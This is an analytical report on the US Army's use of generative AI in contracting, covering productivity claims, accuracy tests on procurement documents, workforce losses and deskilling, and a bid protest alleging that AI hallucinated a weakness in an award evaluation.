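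*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a paper from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, estimates a lower figure, with generative AI raising labour productivity across the Defense Department by as much as 17%. For administrative and knowledge work, the paper uses 25.1%. This figure also comes from a model. The paper adds 25.1% to a working year of 2,080 hours and counts the result as 2,602 hours of output, without any staff having been timed.

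### A 200-day purchase

A tool can only shorten the steps it works on, even if it is as fast as its supplier claims. Suppose, as an illustration, that a purchase takes 200 working days from the first statement of need to the signed contract, and the requirement package takes 30 of them. If AI produced the package instantly and nobody had to check it, the purchase would still take 170 days, so the most any drafting tool could save is 15%.

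Checking the package reduces the saving, and so does correcting any errors that get through:

Share saved = (30 − drafting − checking − later corrections) ÷ 200

| Illustrative case | Drafting (days) | Checking (days) | Later corrections (days) | Days saved | Share of 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant package, no checking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15% |
| Quick check | 1 | 5 | 0 | 24 | 12% |
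| Thorough check | 1 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 9.5% |
| Quick check that misses a serious error | 1 | 5 | 20 | 4 | 2% |

In the last case, the reviewer might miss an outdated number on the price sheet, and the Army would then have to correct the solicitation. The thorough check takes five days longer than the quick one, so it saves time overall if it prevents a 20-day delay in more than one purchase in four.

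If AcqBot's 400% claim were right and applied to the whole package, the package would take six days instead of 30, shortening the 200-day purchase by 12%. ATLAS's goal, if it means calendar time, would require saving 80 days. Eliminating the package work entirely would save only 30, so the Army would have to cut the remaining 170 days by 50, or 29%. Those days include bidding, evaluation, price negotiations and approvals.

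Some of the 30 days may also be waiting time. If staff spend 18 of them waiting for engineers to answer questions, AI drafting can affect only the other 12 and save at most 6%.

The upper limit depends on how long the package takes, and rises to 50% if it takes 100 of the 200 days. The example also leaves out delays that a consistent package could prevent later in the purchase. An officer who handles 300 actions a year could use a few free hours on another purchase, even if the first one finishes no sooner. The Army would need to measure staff hours and calendar days separately to know which it had saved.

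### Accuracy on procurement documents

No independent accuracy test of LIGER, the Army's package prototypes, Army MAX or FAST TRACK has turned up. The closest test used real Navy documents and NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot that the Army later blocked. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages*, Nangia and Wardwell (2025) gave NIPRGPT the Navy's rules for written justifications, had it review several justifications, and compared its comments with those of the Navy's own review team.

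NIPRGPT matched four of the reviewers' five comments (80%) on one justification and six of seven (86%) on another. Nangia and Wardwell took the rise as a sign that the system had learned from earlier reviews, but it missed one comment each time, and the samples are too small to show any improvement.

*A Bold New Future*, the slides for the same study by Nangia, Wardwell and Mora, puts the match at over 85%. The two published counts come to 10 of 12, or 83%, so the higher figure may include other documents. NIPRGPT also raised problems that the reviewers had not, which would be valuable if the problems were real, but the slides don't count false alarms. Mora runs Avum, a contractor that works on military purchasing systems, so the test was not fully independent.

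NIPRGPT had more trouble with contract clauses. It identified many that applied, but its results also contained wrong references and missing language. For a contract that paid the company's costs plus a fixed fee, it listed the changes and termination clauses for fixed-price contracts as possibly missing, with a note that another clause might be appropriate. Some of the trouble came from the data files, which left out attachments that might have contained the "missing" clauses, so a contract specialist had to check the full contract.

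Drafting rules is harder than finding faults in a document. Ramirez-Marquez and Gorman (2026), in *Advancing Rule Development from NDAA Text*, tested a system that helps officials update the defence purchasing rules after Congress passes its annual defence law. It works in stages, and its performance fell as it moved from finding text to writing it:

- **Finding the relevant sections of the law:** The system found 323 of the 337 sections that analysts had identified in 14 years of laws, or 96%.
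- **Linking them to existing rules:** The yearly scores ranged from 61% to 87%. The researchers define the score as the share of known links found, but their numbers match an easier measure, the share of sections for which the system found at least half the links. It fell short of half in 94 of 352 sections.
- **Drafting the new rule:** In 172 cases, the drafts scored between 2.0 and 2.3 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities.

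Another AI model scored the drafts by comparing each one with the rule that officials finally adopted. The test was also harsh, because some rules had changed in response to several sections of the law and the system received only one section at a time. The researchers used GPT-4o to summarise public comments and GPT-4.1 in a later version of the drafting process. Both are old models by late 2026, so a current one would probably write better drafts. But the researchers warn that users should not expect the system's citations to be accurate.

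Tests outside procurement also suggest that AI handles routine text better than exceptions. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid a clause in each of 119 recent contracts and asked six models to pick the right one. The models were right 87% of the time, and all six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts. They scored 93.6% when the hidden clause was the usual one for such a contract, but about 60% when the researchers reversed the contracts' orientation, so that the usual clause was presumably no longer the right one. Much of an Army contract is standard text that a contracting officer can copy from a template, so the officer most needs help with the unusual terms.

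Tradewinds' *AI Acquisition Assistant* describes a similar weakness in a chatbot that answers questions about federal purchasing rules. The marketplace's staff judged that the chatbot did better on general questions about the regulations than on specific situations, but they did not publish scores.

A package check also requires judgement about how well a document meets a rule. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested this by having ten models rate documents for compliance with the European Union's AI Act on a five-point scale, then comparing each rating with the median human expert's. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the same rating in 60% of cases, GPT-5 in 57.5% and o3 in 38.3%. The models did better when the researchers reduced the ratings to pass or fail.

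GPT-4o rated documents too high in 42.5% of cases and too low in 5%. In a contracting office, a tool with this bias would approve weak packages. Telling GPT-4o to be harsher removed most of its average bias but made its ratings less accurate overall. Its average error also rose, from 0.56 to 0.72 points, when the researchers withheld the text of the law. This supports the Army's choice of tools that search the rules.

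### Eight models and one missile

The largest direct comparison between AI and acquisition staff is about planning. *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, used the case of the Joint Common Missile, which the Defense Department cancelled in 2004. The programme office had planned for 48 months of development and a cost of $108,000 to $120,000 per missile. An independent estimate put development at 72 to 144 months and the cost at $153,000 per missile.

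Last gave this information to eight models, 30 times each. Each time, the model had to choose between developing the whole missile in one step and adding capabilities in two or three increments. Last then compared the models' choices with those of 31 acquisition professionals from an earlier survey. Six of the models were commercial: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT Instant 5.3 and Thinking 5.4, and the Pro and Thinking versions of Google's Gemini. The other two, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, were open-source.

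The models chose the single step in 96% of the 240 runs, but only 23% of the professionals chose it. Seven of the eight models chose it every time, along with the programme office's optimistic schedule and cost. Claude Sonnet chose two increments in 9 of its 30 runs. The original programme had also planned a single step, and its more successful replacement used increments.

The comparison somewhat favoured the professionals. They were students on a master's course and had discussed the benefits of incremental development just before the survey, whereas the models received no such hint. The programme's cancellation also doesn't prove that the single-step approach caused its failure, and none of the professionals proposed the plan that the military services eventually followed.

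The uniform answers could still mislead contracting offices. A user who gets the same answer from a model 30 times may take this as confirmation, but the model may be repeating one mistake. Asking a different model may not help, since seven of them agreed completely. For the same reason, Ask Sage can miss mistakes when it has models check each other's work.

The other institutions that might have tested these tools have studied different questions. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) covers buying AI for military influence work, and GAO has reviewed how agencies buy AI, not how they use it to buy other things. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Mayer, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing language models on a range of tasks and with varied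 wording, because the same system can summarise well and draft badly.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The Army's main protection against all these errors is a human reviewer. "The human is going to read the whole thing," Chaillan said in Breaking Defense's *Trust but verif-AI*. The article points out that people often don't, and describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. To help, Ask Sage gives the reviewer a report on sections that may be unclear or risky. This could direct attention to the right places, but it could also encourage the reviewer to skim the rest.

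The Army has not published figures on how often its reviewers miss an AI tool's errors, and the tests described here did not measure it. Garciga's account of the job descriptions gives a rough idea of how much checking was possible. Three people working full time for two weeks have 240 hours, or about 29 seconds for each of the 30,000 descriptions, even if they did nothing else. They may have checked a sample, which is reasonable for routine records but would work poorly for a requirement package, where one wrong number can hold up the purchase.

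An office could test its own reviewers with little effort by planting 10 known errors in a practice package and counting how many they find. If they find eight, a real package with 10 errors would probably go out with about two still in it. The office could then compare that result with how the same reviewers do on a package that a person wrote.

It may also matter whether AI writes the documents or checks them. In the Navy and Incirlik trials, people wrote the documents and AI checked them, whereas the Army's package tools do much of the writing and people check it. A false alarm from an AI checker wastes a few minutes, and any fault it misses was already in the document, but an AI writer adds new mistakes, which reviewers have to find in text they did not write. Haroun argues for using AI as the checker, partly because contracting officers could lose expertise if they get used to accepting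 AI drafts. Eudia sells that kind of tool, but the argument is sound. The Navy's result of 10 matching comments out of 12 is therefore some evidence that AI can help review a package, but not that it can write one.

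## How is the work of contracting staff changing?

Army contracting staff have mostly learned to use AI from each other, through contests and short sessions at work. Army leaders now want them to spend less time on documents and more on advice and negotiation. The acquisition workforce has lost about one in eight of its people in a year, including many of its youngest. We found no public test of whether people who learn the job with AI can still find its mistakes.

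### The AI Innovation Challenge

In the same months that ASA(ALT) launched #CalibrateAI, ACC was trying a different tool. The command had a directive to bring CamoGPT, the Army's own chatbot, into its work. Heather Duffy, a procurement analyst, and Jeff Moore, a data scientist, turned the directive into a contest for the first quarter of fiscal 2025 (October to December 2024). They went from idea to launch in a week, according to *Catalyzing Change* (Groom, 2025).

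More than 1,800 people joined the training sessions. If they were all contracting staff, that was about a fifth of the Army's total. They produced 84 entries (the Army later said 85). The most successful idea came from Dave Chiola and Kelly Griffin at Aberdeen Proving Ground, who had each used the transcript of a Microsoft Teams meeting to produce minutes and a list of follow-up tasks. ACC adopted it across the command. Another team used CamoGPT to create a training programme in hours instead of weeks. These are ordinary office tasks, and fairly safe ones to give to AI, because someone who was at the meeting can see when the minutes are wrong.

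A second contest, against the Air Force, drew 225 entries. ACC submitted 198 of them, according to Rawlinson (2025), in *Game On*, which leaves 27 for the Air Force. ACC's best entries were closer to contracting:

- One combined templates to produce the formal determinations that a purchase needs.
- Another used CamoGPT to write emails about finished contracts that still had to be closed out, and Microsoft software to send them and share the documents.
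- A third analysed a performance work statement and helped staff build the summary of what the contractor must achieve.

A standout Air Force entry turned training slides into podcasts of eight to 20 minutes, with two AI hosts.

It's unclear how the judges chose. ACC's commander, Maj. Gen. Douglas Lowrey, had challenged the Air Force to see who could produce "more and better use cases", and Rawlinson declares everyone the winner. Neither Groom nor Rawlinson mentions scores, accuracy tests or timed trials, so the contests are good evidence that staff were interested and had ideas, but weak evidence that the ideas worked. Duffy herself warned that the AI is "not always accurate" and that people "still need to use their brains".

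### Learning on the job

ACC also set up a shared workspace in CamoGPT and loaded it with key regulations so staff could ask questions about them. Duffy and Moore planned a "master class" on AI and on writing prompts, the instructions a user gives to a model.

Contract specialists did some of the teaching. *ACC-RI workforce embracing* (De La Cruz, 2025) describes a session on Ask Sage that Chris Pegg, a contract specialist at ACC's Rock Island centre, led for colleagues on 28 August 2025. Pegg showed them how to use the tool to draft and review justifications for limited competition, process invoices and make templates. Much of the session was about prompts. For example, a specialist who asks for "a work statement for generator maintenance" will probably get a generic one, but has a better chance of getting something usable by adding the number of generators, the service interval and the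 office's template. Pegg also told colleagues they had to check the output.

Formal training has been slower to include AI. The Army Acquisition School in Huntsville, Alabama, has added it to the curriculum, and the timetable Richardson gives for a five-day pilot course includes a 45-minute session on using AI tools. Hames (2026) reports in *2026 ACMA Summit Success* that Colleen Sweeney, the Army's functional adviser for contracting, also wants to use interactive gaming software so that staff can practise where mistakes do no harm.

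Some specialists outside the Army recommend much more than this. *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026), written by a group that includes several researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, proposes that staff complete training for their own role before they may use AI for work that affects decisions. Contract specialists would learn to check citations and spot warning signs, and supervisors would learn to set standards for accepting an output. Staff would also rehearse stepping in when a tool goes wrong. No Army requirement of this kind has turned up.

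### What AI should do and what people should decide

Jewell, the ACC innovation chief who wants the Army to "think smaller" about AI, has published the most detailed account by an Army practitioner of how to divide the work:

| Work | What AI could do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Check a long proposal line by line and look for unusual patterns | Deciding whether the price is fair and reasonable |
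| Negotiation | Play the other side in a rehearsal | Developing the strategy |
| Evaluating bids | Summarise proposals, help narrow the field, draft narratives | The evaluation and the choice |
| Documents | Write most of a draft | Questioning, correcting and finishing it |
| Managing the contract | Turn an inspector's notes into a report and draft a performance assessment | Inspecting the work and judging the contractor |

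Jewell supports this by arguing that contracting staff lack time more than anything else. Doing the same work faster causes stress and worsens the results, but spending months on a statement of work is not sustainable either. If AI takes over the routine reading and writing, staff can talk to companies earlier and prepare better for negotiations.

Jewell thinks users need to know what a good result looks like, but not how a model works. They should ask whether the output is what they expected, what is missing and what is inaccurate. Jewell compares this with Excel, where an accountant needs to understand the accounts but not the program's code. However, a language model can invent a clause, as Jewell acknowledges in describing hallucinations, while Excel adds the same column correctly every time. A user of AI therefore needs to know more about the subject than a user of Excel does.

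Narrowing the list of companies is also harder to separate from choosing among them than the table suggests. If an AI tool cuts 40 companies to 10 and an official picks one of the 10, the tool has in effect rejected the other 30. Roe and Turnipseed would require a person to review the reasoning and approve the output whenever AI helps limit the eligible companies. They would also bar AI from recommending whether a company is eligible or responsible, though it could still find information or help with drafting.

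In DVIDS's *Contracting Experience Episode 78*, an Air Force contracting podcast, the guest emphasizes different skills, naming curiosity and problem-solving as the most important to develop. The guest also reports that more than 70,000 people now use AcqBot, the contract-writing tool. Curiosity would help someone find new uses for a tool like that, but spotting a missing termination clause takes the kind of knowledge Jewell has in mind.

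### Fewer people, and fewer mentors

The Army expanded its use of AI while it was losing staff. The Deferred Resignation Program, which began in early 2025, let federal civilians agree to resign and keep their pay for a period before they left. Markon reports that about 15,000 Army civilians had approval to take part by August 2025. According to Richardson's figures, 2,877 of the 32,519 eligible civilians in the acquisition workforce (8.8%) left this way between January 2025 and March 2026. The share was 10.4% in what appears to be ASA(ALT)'s own organisation, which ran #CalibrateAI.

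Those 2,877 people took 43,478 years of experience with them, or about 15 years each. Their departures equal about two-thirds of the drop in civilian acquisition staff between April 2025 and April 2026, so other departures and unfilled jobs must also have contributed.

Army accounts differ on how evenly the losses fell. Richardson's slides describe them as proportional across commands and functions. A month later, a column under Richardson's name in *From the DACM* (Harrison, 2026) described them as uneven, with some areas "critically short of talent". Both could be true. Contracting made up 28.2% of the workforce before and after the losses, but an individual office could still have lost its only expert on software pricing.

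The age of the people who left may matter more than their number. The Army expected to lose people close to retirement, but it is also looking into "unexpected, elevated attrition" among younger staff. Marino reports that Richardson described a loss of senior expertise and a smaller junior pipeline. The Army therefore has fewer experienced people to teach new staff, and fewer new staff who could later replace its experts.

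In 1989 Congress began a series of cuts that eventually halved the defence acquisition workforce, according to Tillipman and Schooner's *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce*. In 2007 a federal panel found a severe shortage of procurement staff with five to 15 years of experience. Staff with that much experience would have joined between 1992 and 2002, when agencies were cutting staff. If the pattern repeats, the Army will feel the loss of its young staff most in the 2030s, when they would have been checking other people's work.

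Tillipman and Schooner, who teach procurement law at George Washington University, also point out that the government is rewriting its main purchasing rules while advanced training has become scarce. Staff have to learn the new rules and the new tools at the same time. Roe and Turnipseed warn that people short of time are more likely to defer to an AI system, so the cuts could weaken human review even if the tools stay as accurate as they are now.

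### The Army Business Advisor

At their Pentagon meeting in April 2026, the Army's contracting leaders discussed a role they call the "Army Business Advisor". McCreary and Stock describe it as a model for "proactive, strategic engagement in acquisition" but do not list its duties or say whether it is a new job or a new description of an existing one.

The idea seems to be for contracting staff to get involved earlier. An article from the Defense Logistics Agency argues that the biggest gains in efficiency come at the start of a purchase, when someone must state clearly what the military needs. With the generators, an adviser might visit the brigade before anyone writes a document and ask whether monthly service is really necessary. The adviser might also know that the manufacturer does not release its repair manuals, which would limit competition. Discussing these issues early could save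 more time than using a tool to draft the wrong requirement quickly.

In *The Algorithmic Battlefield*, Khurana (2026), a contracting officer, calls for a similar change for the Army's uniformed contracting staff, from "transactional managers" to strategic leaders. Khurana lists the training they need, including data science, cybersecurity, the ethics of military AI and how to buy computing power and energy. Most of this would help them buy AI, but it would do less to help them check a work statement that AI has written. The list is for soldiers, but 94% of the Army's acquisition workforce is civilian.

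An adviser needs to have seen many purchases succeed and many fail. The role is therefore hardest to fill after experienced staff have left, and filling it in the future depends on today's junior staff gaining that experience.

### Can juniors check what they never learned to write?

The leaders at the April meeting argued that AI makes expertise more necessary. The tests on procurement documents partly support this, because AI was better at finding faults in documents than at drafting rules, and its output still needed someone who knew the subject. But the argument does not explain where the Army's next experts will come from.

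In January 2025, Ryan Novak of MITRE told Luckenbaugh that hiring, skills, processes and regulations would "fundamentally change" within three to five years. It is too early to judge that forecast. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, wanted some acquisition professionals to be computer or data scientists instead of aerospace engineers. The regulations have already changed a great deal, but because of a government-wide rewrite rather than AI. No figures have turned up showing the Army hiring different kinds of people for contracting.

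Novak also co-wrote *Keeping Humans in Command*, which contains the clearest warning about junior staff. If AI routinely drafts requirements and evaluations, newer staff "may never fully develop the tacit expertise" they need to notice an unrealistic assumption or a hidden risk. Villanova University's *From Strategists to System Navigators* calls this "deskilling by design" and recommends that younger staff rotate through negotiations and contract management as well as working with automated tools. The university sells a certificate in contract management, so it stands to gain from this concern, but rotation is a sensible and fairly cheap precaution.

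Some junior staff can already leave most of their drafting to AI. In April 2026 a contracting brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, introduced three AI agents on GenAI.mil, according to Mission and Installation Contracting Command's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026). One helps with market research reports, one develops performance work statements and one reviews them. A new specialist could therefore have one agent write a work statement and another review it, and contribute little. The command has not said which parts of this work, if any, new staff must do themselves.

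If the specialist had to write the generator statement by hand, they would have to decide when the 24 hours for a repair begin and who supplies the parts. Later, reading a summary of Company 12's reply, they would be more likely to wonder whether its 24-hour promise came with a condition about parts. Someone who had only approved drafts might never have thought about such a condition.

But juniors learn almost nothing from repeatedly copying a standard clause from a template, and they would lose little if a machine did it. AI could also help them learn, for example by playing a tough negotiator, as Jewell suggests. The worry about lost learning seems justified for work statements, price analysis and evaluations, where the writer has to make choices, but exaggerated for forms.

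The Army could test this concern by having one group of new specialists draft by hand for six months while another uses AI from the start, then giving both groups the same flawed package to review without AI. If the second group found as many errors as the first, the concern would look much weaker.

### The views of staff and unions

It is hard to tell from public sources what staff think of the change. No survey of Army contracting staff about AI was found. Contest entrants left comments such as "This saved me hours!", but they had chosen to enter and the Army chose which comments to publish. Novak saw cultural resistance as a major barrier to AI in acquisition, and Jewell's essay refers to "excitement (and fear)".

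Federal unions have been more critical, though not about contracting in particular. IFPTE Local 777's *2026 Legislative Priority* (2026), from a branch of a union for professional and technical workers, supports "responsible innovation" but says AI must add to human judgement, not replace it. Army leaders use almost the same words, but they and the union disagree about who decides, because the union objects to agencies introducing AI unilaterally and wants to protect collective bargaining. In The Jackpot's *Dangerous AI*, union members at the Army Corps of Engineers go further, warning that privately developed AI will replace the quality checks that government workers carry out. Their main concern is public infrastructure, but contracting staff also do such checks.

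Unions now have less power to negotiate over these changes. On 9 April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo directing the termination of hundreds of union contracts. More than 20 affiliates of two unions sued, according to the American Federation of Government Employees, one of the two. Federal News Network's *Unions sue DoD over termination of collective bargaining agreements* (2026) describes one of the unions' examples, an Army employee who had no way to challenge a performance improvement plan after the union contract ended. The suit is about bargaining rights in general, but a contract specialist could face the same difficulty if a manager expected twice as many packages because of AI and left no time to check them.

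## What happens when AI helps to choose a winning bid?

If an AI tool misreads a bid, its mistake can end up in the report that an Army official uses to choose the winner. TRAX International, which lost a contract worth about $450 million, says this happened to its bid. The Army has admitted recording a weakness by mistake, but there is no public proof that AI was involved. No known ruling addresses how far an agency may rely on AI when it evaluates bids.

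### How the Army picks a winner

In a large purchase, a source selection evaluation board lists each bid's strengths and weaknesses and gives ratings such as "Good" or "Outstanding". A separate official, the source selection authority, decides whether a better bid is worth a higher price and explains the choice in writing.

Suppose two companies bid to maintain the brigade's generators, one for $120,000 and the other for $132,000. The board writes that the cheaper company has no plan for replacing a sick mechanic, and the official decides the other bid is worth the extra $12,000. If the plan was on page 14 of the proposal and the board missed it, the official has paid more to avoid a problem the cheaper company had already planned for. The official would discover the mistake only by checking the proposal.

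The board can bring AI into this process. ACC's FAST TRACK, for example, drafts findings for evaluators to check. The official may therefore read text that began as AI output, even without using an AI tool.

In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026), a lawyer who represents contractors, argues that section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires independent, documented judgement from human evaluators. The section's traditional wording is narrower. It requires the deciding official to exercise independent judgement but allows them to use reports prepared by other people. It does not cover reports drafted by software.

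### The White Sands contract

On 23 May 2025 the Army asked for bids to provide engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. Three companies replied. One was TRAX, and another was Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that had held the existing contract since December 2019. The Army's assessment of the two appears in GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the decision on TRAX's protest:

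| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Continuity of operations | Good | Outstanding |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Significant strengths | 1 | 5 |
| Other strengths | 4 | 4 |
| Weaknesses | 1 | None listed |
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

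(The strengths and weaknesses are for management and continuity together.)

The official chose Southwest Range, although its price was $29.4 million, or 7%, higher. Under the solicitation, technical quality and the other non-price factors together counted for significantly more than price.

TRAX protested to GAO, objecting among other things to the weakness, which concerned how it would reassign the current contractor's staff. The evaluators had written that TRAX would do this by "mirroring" the range's own organisation. TRAX said its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that nothing in the relevant part described such an approach. The Army conceded that it had recorded the weakness in error.

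On 14 May 2026 GAO denied the protest and agreed with the Army that the error was harmless. The official had listed the weakness when comparing the bids but not used it to explain why Southwest Range was better. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, which counted for much less than management and staffing. GAO did not mention AI in its analysis of the error.

GAO also checked the winner's proposal for some of the strengths the Army had seen in it. TRAX said that Southwest Range had offered to keep 97% of the current staff, not the 100% the Army credited. GAO found that 97% was the share the company had kept at the start of its existing contract, and that the new proposal aimed to keep everyone. The Army had also praised a management structure with few layers, which the company's organisation chart supported. GAO rejected TRAX's other complaints too, including one about a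 conflict of interest.

A 7% premium is not in itself suspicious. The same two companies competed for work at three other Army test centres, and that time TRAX won with the higher price. Its $780 million contract cost 7.6% more than Southwest Range's $725 million offer, and GAO upheld the award, according to Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026). In a 2019 opinion, Judge Kaplan dealt with an earlier suit over the White Sands work, which TRAX brought after the Army excluded it from a previous competition there.

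### Was it an AI hallucination?

In late July 2026 TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears bid protests, asking it to order a new evaluation and a new decision. TRAX alleges that the Army's AI hallucinated several times and made TRAX's bid look weaker than its rival's, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. TRAX calls the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" and says nobody on the board checked it.

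The Army says the deciding official did not use AI to evaluate the proposals. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. TRAX also argues that the official simply adopted the board's findings. If that is right, AI could still have influenced the award through those findings.

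| Claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| The Army recorded a weakness by mistake | The Army conceded this |
| The mistake did not affect the result | GAO found this, and TRAX disputes it in court |
| The deciding official used AI | The Army says this did not happen |
| The evaluation board used AI | Unknown |
| AI invented the weakness | TRAX alleges this without public proof |

A person could have made this mistake, although it looks like something a language model might write. TRAX's proposal referred to mirroring once, so an evaluator might have remembered the word and attached it to the wrong section. Anyone who searched the proposal for "mirror" would probably have noticed the mistake within minutes, so it is better evidence of poor checking than of AI use.

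Removing it would also leave Southwest Range with five significant strengths to TRAX's one. TRAX needs to cast doubt on those strengths, and it argues that the Army's record does not show whether a board member or an AI tool identified them. GAO discussed three of them and found support for each in Southwest Range's proposal, so AI did not invent those three. A tool could still have distorted the comparison by overlooking good points in TRAX's bid, but there is no public evidence that it did.

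No source connects the White Sands evaluation with #CalibrateAI, FAST TRACK or any other named tool. LIGER's free trial was due to end about two months before the Army asked for these bids.

### What a losing bidder has to prove

A company that protests an award must show that the agency made a mistake. GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable, followed the solicitation and complied with procurement law, but does not score the bids again. The company must also show "prejudice", meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the mistake.

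The Court of Federal Claims reviews the Army's decision independently and does not have to agree with GAO. It asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means it had no rational basis or broke the rules in an important way. One Army award failed this test because the Army had not explained why a cheaper, slightly lower-rated bid was the best value. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, described the Army's decision as "bereft of rationale".

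Prejudice matters in court too:

- In November 2025 the court rejected a protest over a $128.9 million Energy Department contract because the company would have lost even without the agency's error, according to Lyskawa (2025), in *Judge Says Bid Protester Had No Shot At $128M DOE Award*.
- In a case about technical publications for Army aviation, the court found that the protester had a "substantial chance" of winning under a proper evaluation and ruled in its favour, as Setty (2026), in *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract*, reported.
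- The court ordered the Air Force to repeat a price analysis after finding "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could win work, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*.

TRAX argues that removing the weakness could have changed the result. This is plausible, because TRAX bid $29.4 million less than the winner, Southwest Range, and had the same overall technical rating. However, the official's written explanation relied on Southwest Range's strengths, which counts against TRAX's argument.

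Federal News Network reports that no federal acquisition rule specifies how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Existing rules can still apply to many of the errors AI might cause. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) gives several examples, such as a tool that misstates a proposal or judges it on a criterion that wasn't in the solicitation. A company can protest such errors without proving that AI made them.

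Proof of AI use could still help TRAX in two ways. Courts usually defer to an agency's judgement, and TRAX argues that an algorithm does not deserve the same deference. That argument is strong if evaluators passed on a tool's findings unread, but much weaker if they checked each finding against the proposal and agreed with it, because the judgement was then their own. Proof that a tool had invented one weakness would also give the court a reason to doubt the board's other findings, which might turn a harmless error into a serious one.

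Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove "a human meaningfully reviewed" what AI produced. No ruling setting this requirement has turned up, and other experts thought TRAX would struggle to show that the award was arbitrary. Rushing expects the most interesting information to emerge if the case survives a motion to dismiss and TRAX can demand documents from the Army. But the court normally decides bid protests on the agency's record and allows only limited requests for more. There may also be little to find if the board used a tool and didn't save its output.

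No ruling in TRAX's case had turned up by early December 2026. Justia's *U.S. Court of Federal Claims Case Law* lists 15 opinions from 26 October to 9 November, none of them in this case. The court often seals protest opinions at first to let companies remove confidential details, so a recent ruling might not be public yet.

### The Salient CRGT protest

Salient CRGT made a similar allegation in an earlier protest, then dropped it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the government, had ordered cloud services from Omni Fed. Salient CRGT, a losing bidder, alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators.

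The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient did not respond to this in its next filing, so GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned, according to GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), issued on 5 January. GAO therefore never decided whether an agency may use AI in this way. The agency's reply also did not rule out that it had, because a human evaluator can use an AI tool. Timm says that Salient dropped the allegation for lack of evidence, but GAO does not give Salient's reason.

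Proof might not have helped Salient anyway, a problem that TRAX does not have. Salient had bid $550.2 million and Omni $472.2 million. GAO reasoned that even if the agency had raised both of Salient's low ratings to the highest level, Salient would at best have matched Omni on quality while costing $78 million more.

### Do the White House rules apply to the Army?

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on AI on 3 April 2025. The main one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), introduces safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including a person's or company's civil rights, access to critical government resources or services, and human safety.

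An agency that uses high-impact AI has to:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment and have someone who did not help develop the system review it
- keep monitoring its performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give people affected by a decision access to a human review and, when appropriate, an appeal
- take feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

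Agencies had a year to document that their high-impact uses of AI met the requirements, and they must stop any that do not. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances. A small, short pilot is exempt if that officer approves it, but this exemption would be less suited to a tool already in use, such as FAST TRACK.

Timm has "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact, but the OMB memo leaves more room for argument. OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, and choosing contractors is not one of them, although the list is not exhaustive. A company could argue that a contract is a critical government resource. The agency could reply that its evaluators' judgement, not the tool's output, was the principal basis for the award.

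OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a decision without being a principal basis for it. But a system can still be high-impact when a human oversees it, so a human-in-the-loop rule like the pilot's would not be enough to rule that out. A tool that only checks whether a bid is under the page limit probably falls outside the definition, unless its result alone disqualifies a company. One that writes the weaknesses in a board's report is much more likely to be high-impact.

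Timm also says that the Defense Department is exempt from both memos, but their text does not support this. The main memo covers military departments, and its safeguards exclude only intelligence agencies and AI within national security systems. The legal definition of those systems leaves out routine administrative and business software. The phrase Timm quotes, "except for the Department of Defense", comes from narrower exemptions, under which the department does not have to submit or publish an annual inventory of its AI uses, or describe them in a public AI strategy.

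The department read an earlier version of the rules in a similar way. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) said the department was exempt from the inventory but would identify risky uses and apply the required safeguards. OMB has since replaced M-24-10, so the statement is evidence only of past policy.

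The safeguards therefore appear to bind the Army when it uses high-impact AI on ordinary business systems. But the Army does not have to publish a list of those uses, so a bidder cannot easily find out whether the Army considers a tool high-impact. No public decision on FAST TRACK has been found.

Publishing an inventory does not solve the problem if agencies understate the impact of their tools. Timm counted more than 50 AI uses connected with procurement or administration in civilian agencies' 2026 inventories, and the agencies had labelled only one high-impact. In June 2026 the inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs criticised the department's leaders for treating AI chat tools like search engines. That review covered clinical use, but an agency could make the same mistake with a tool that reads bids.

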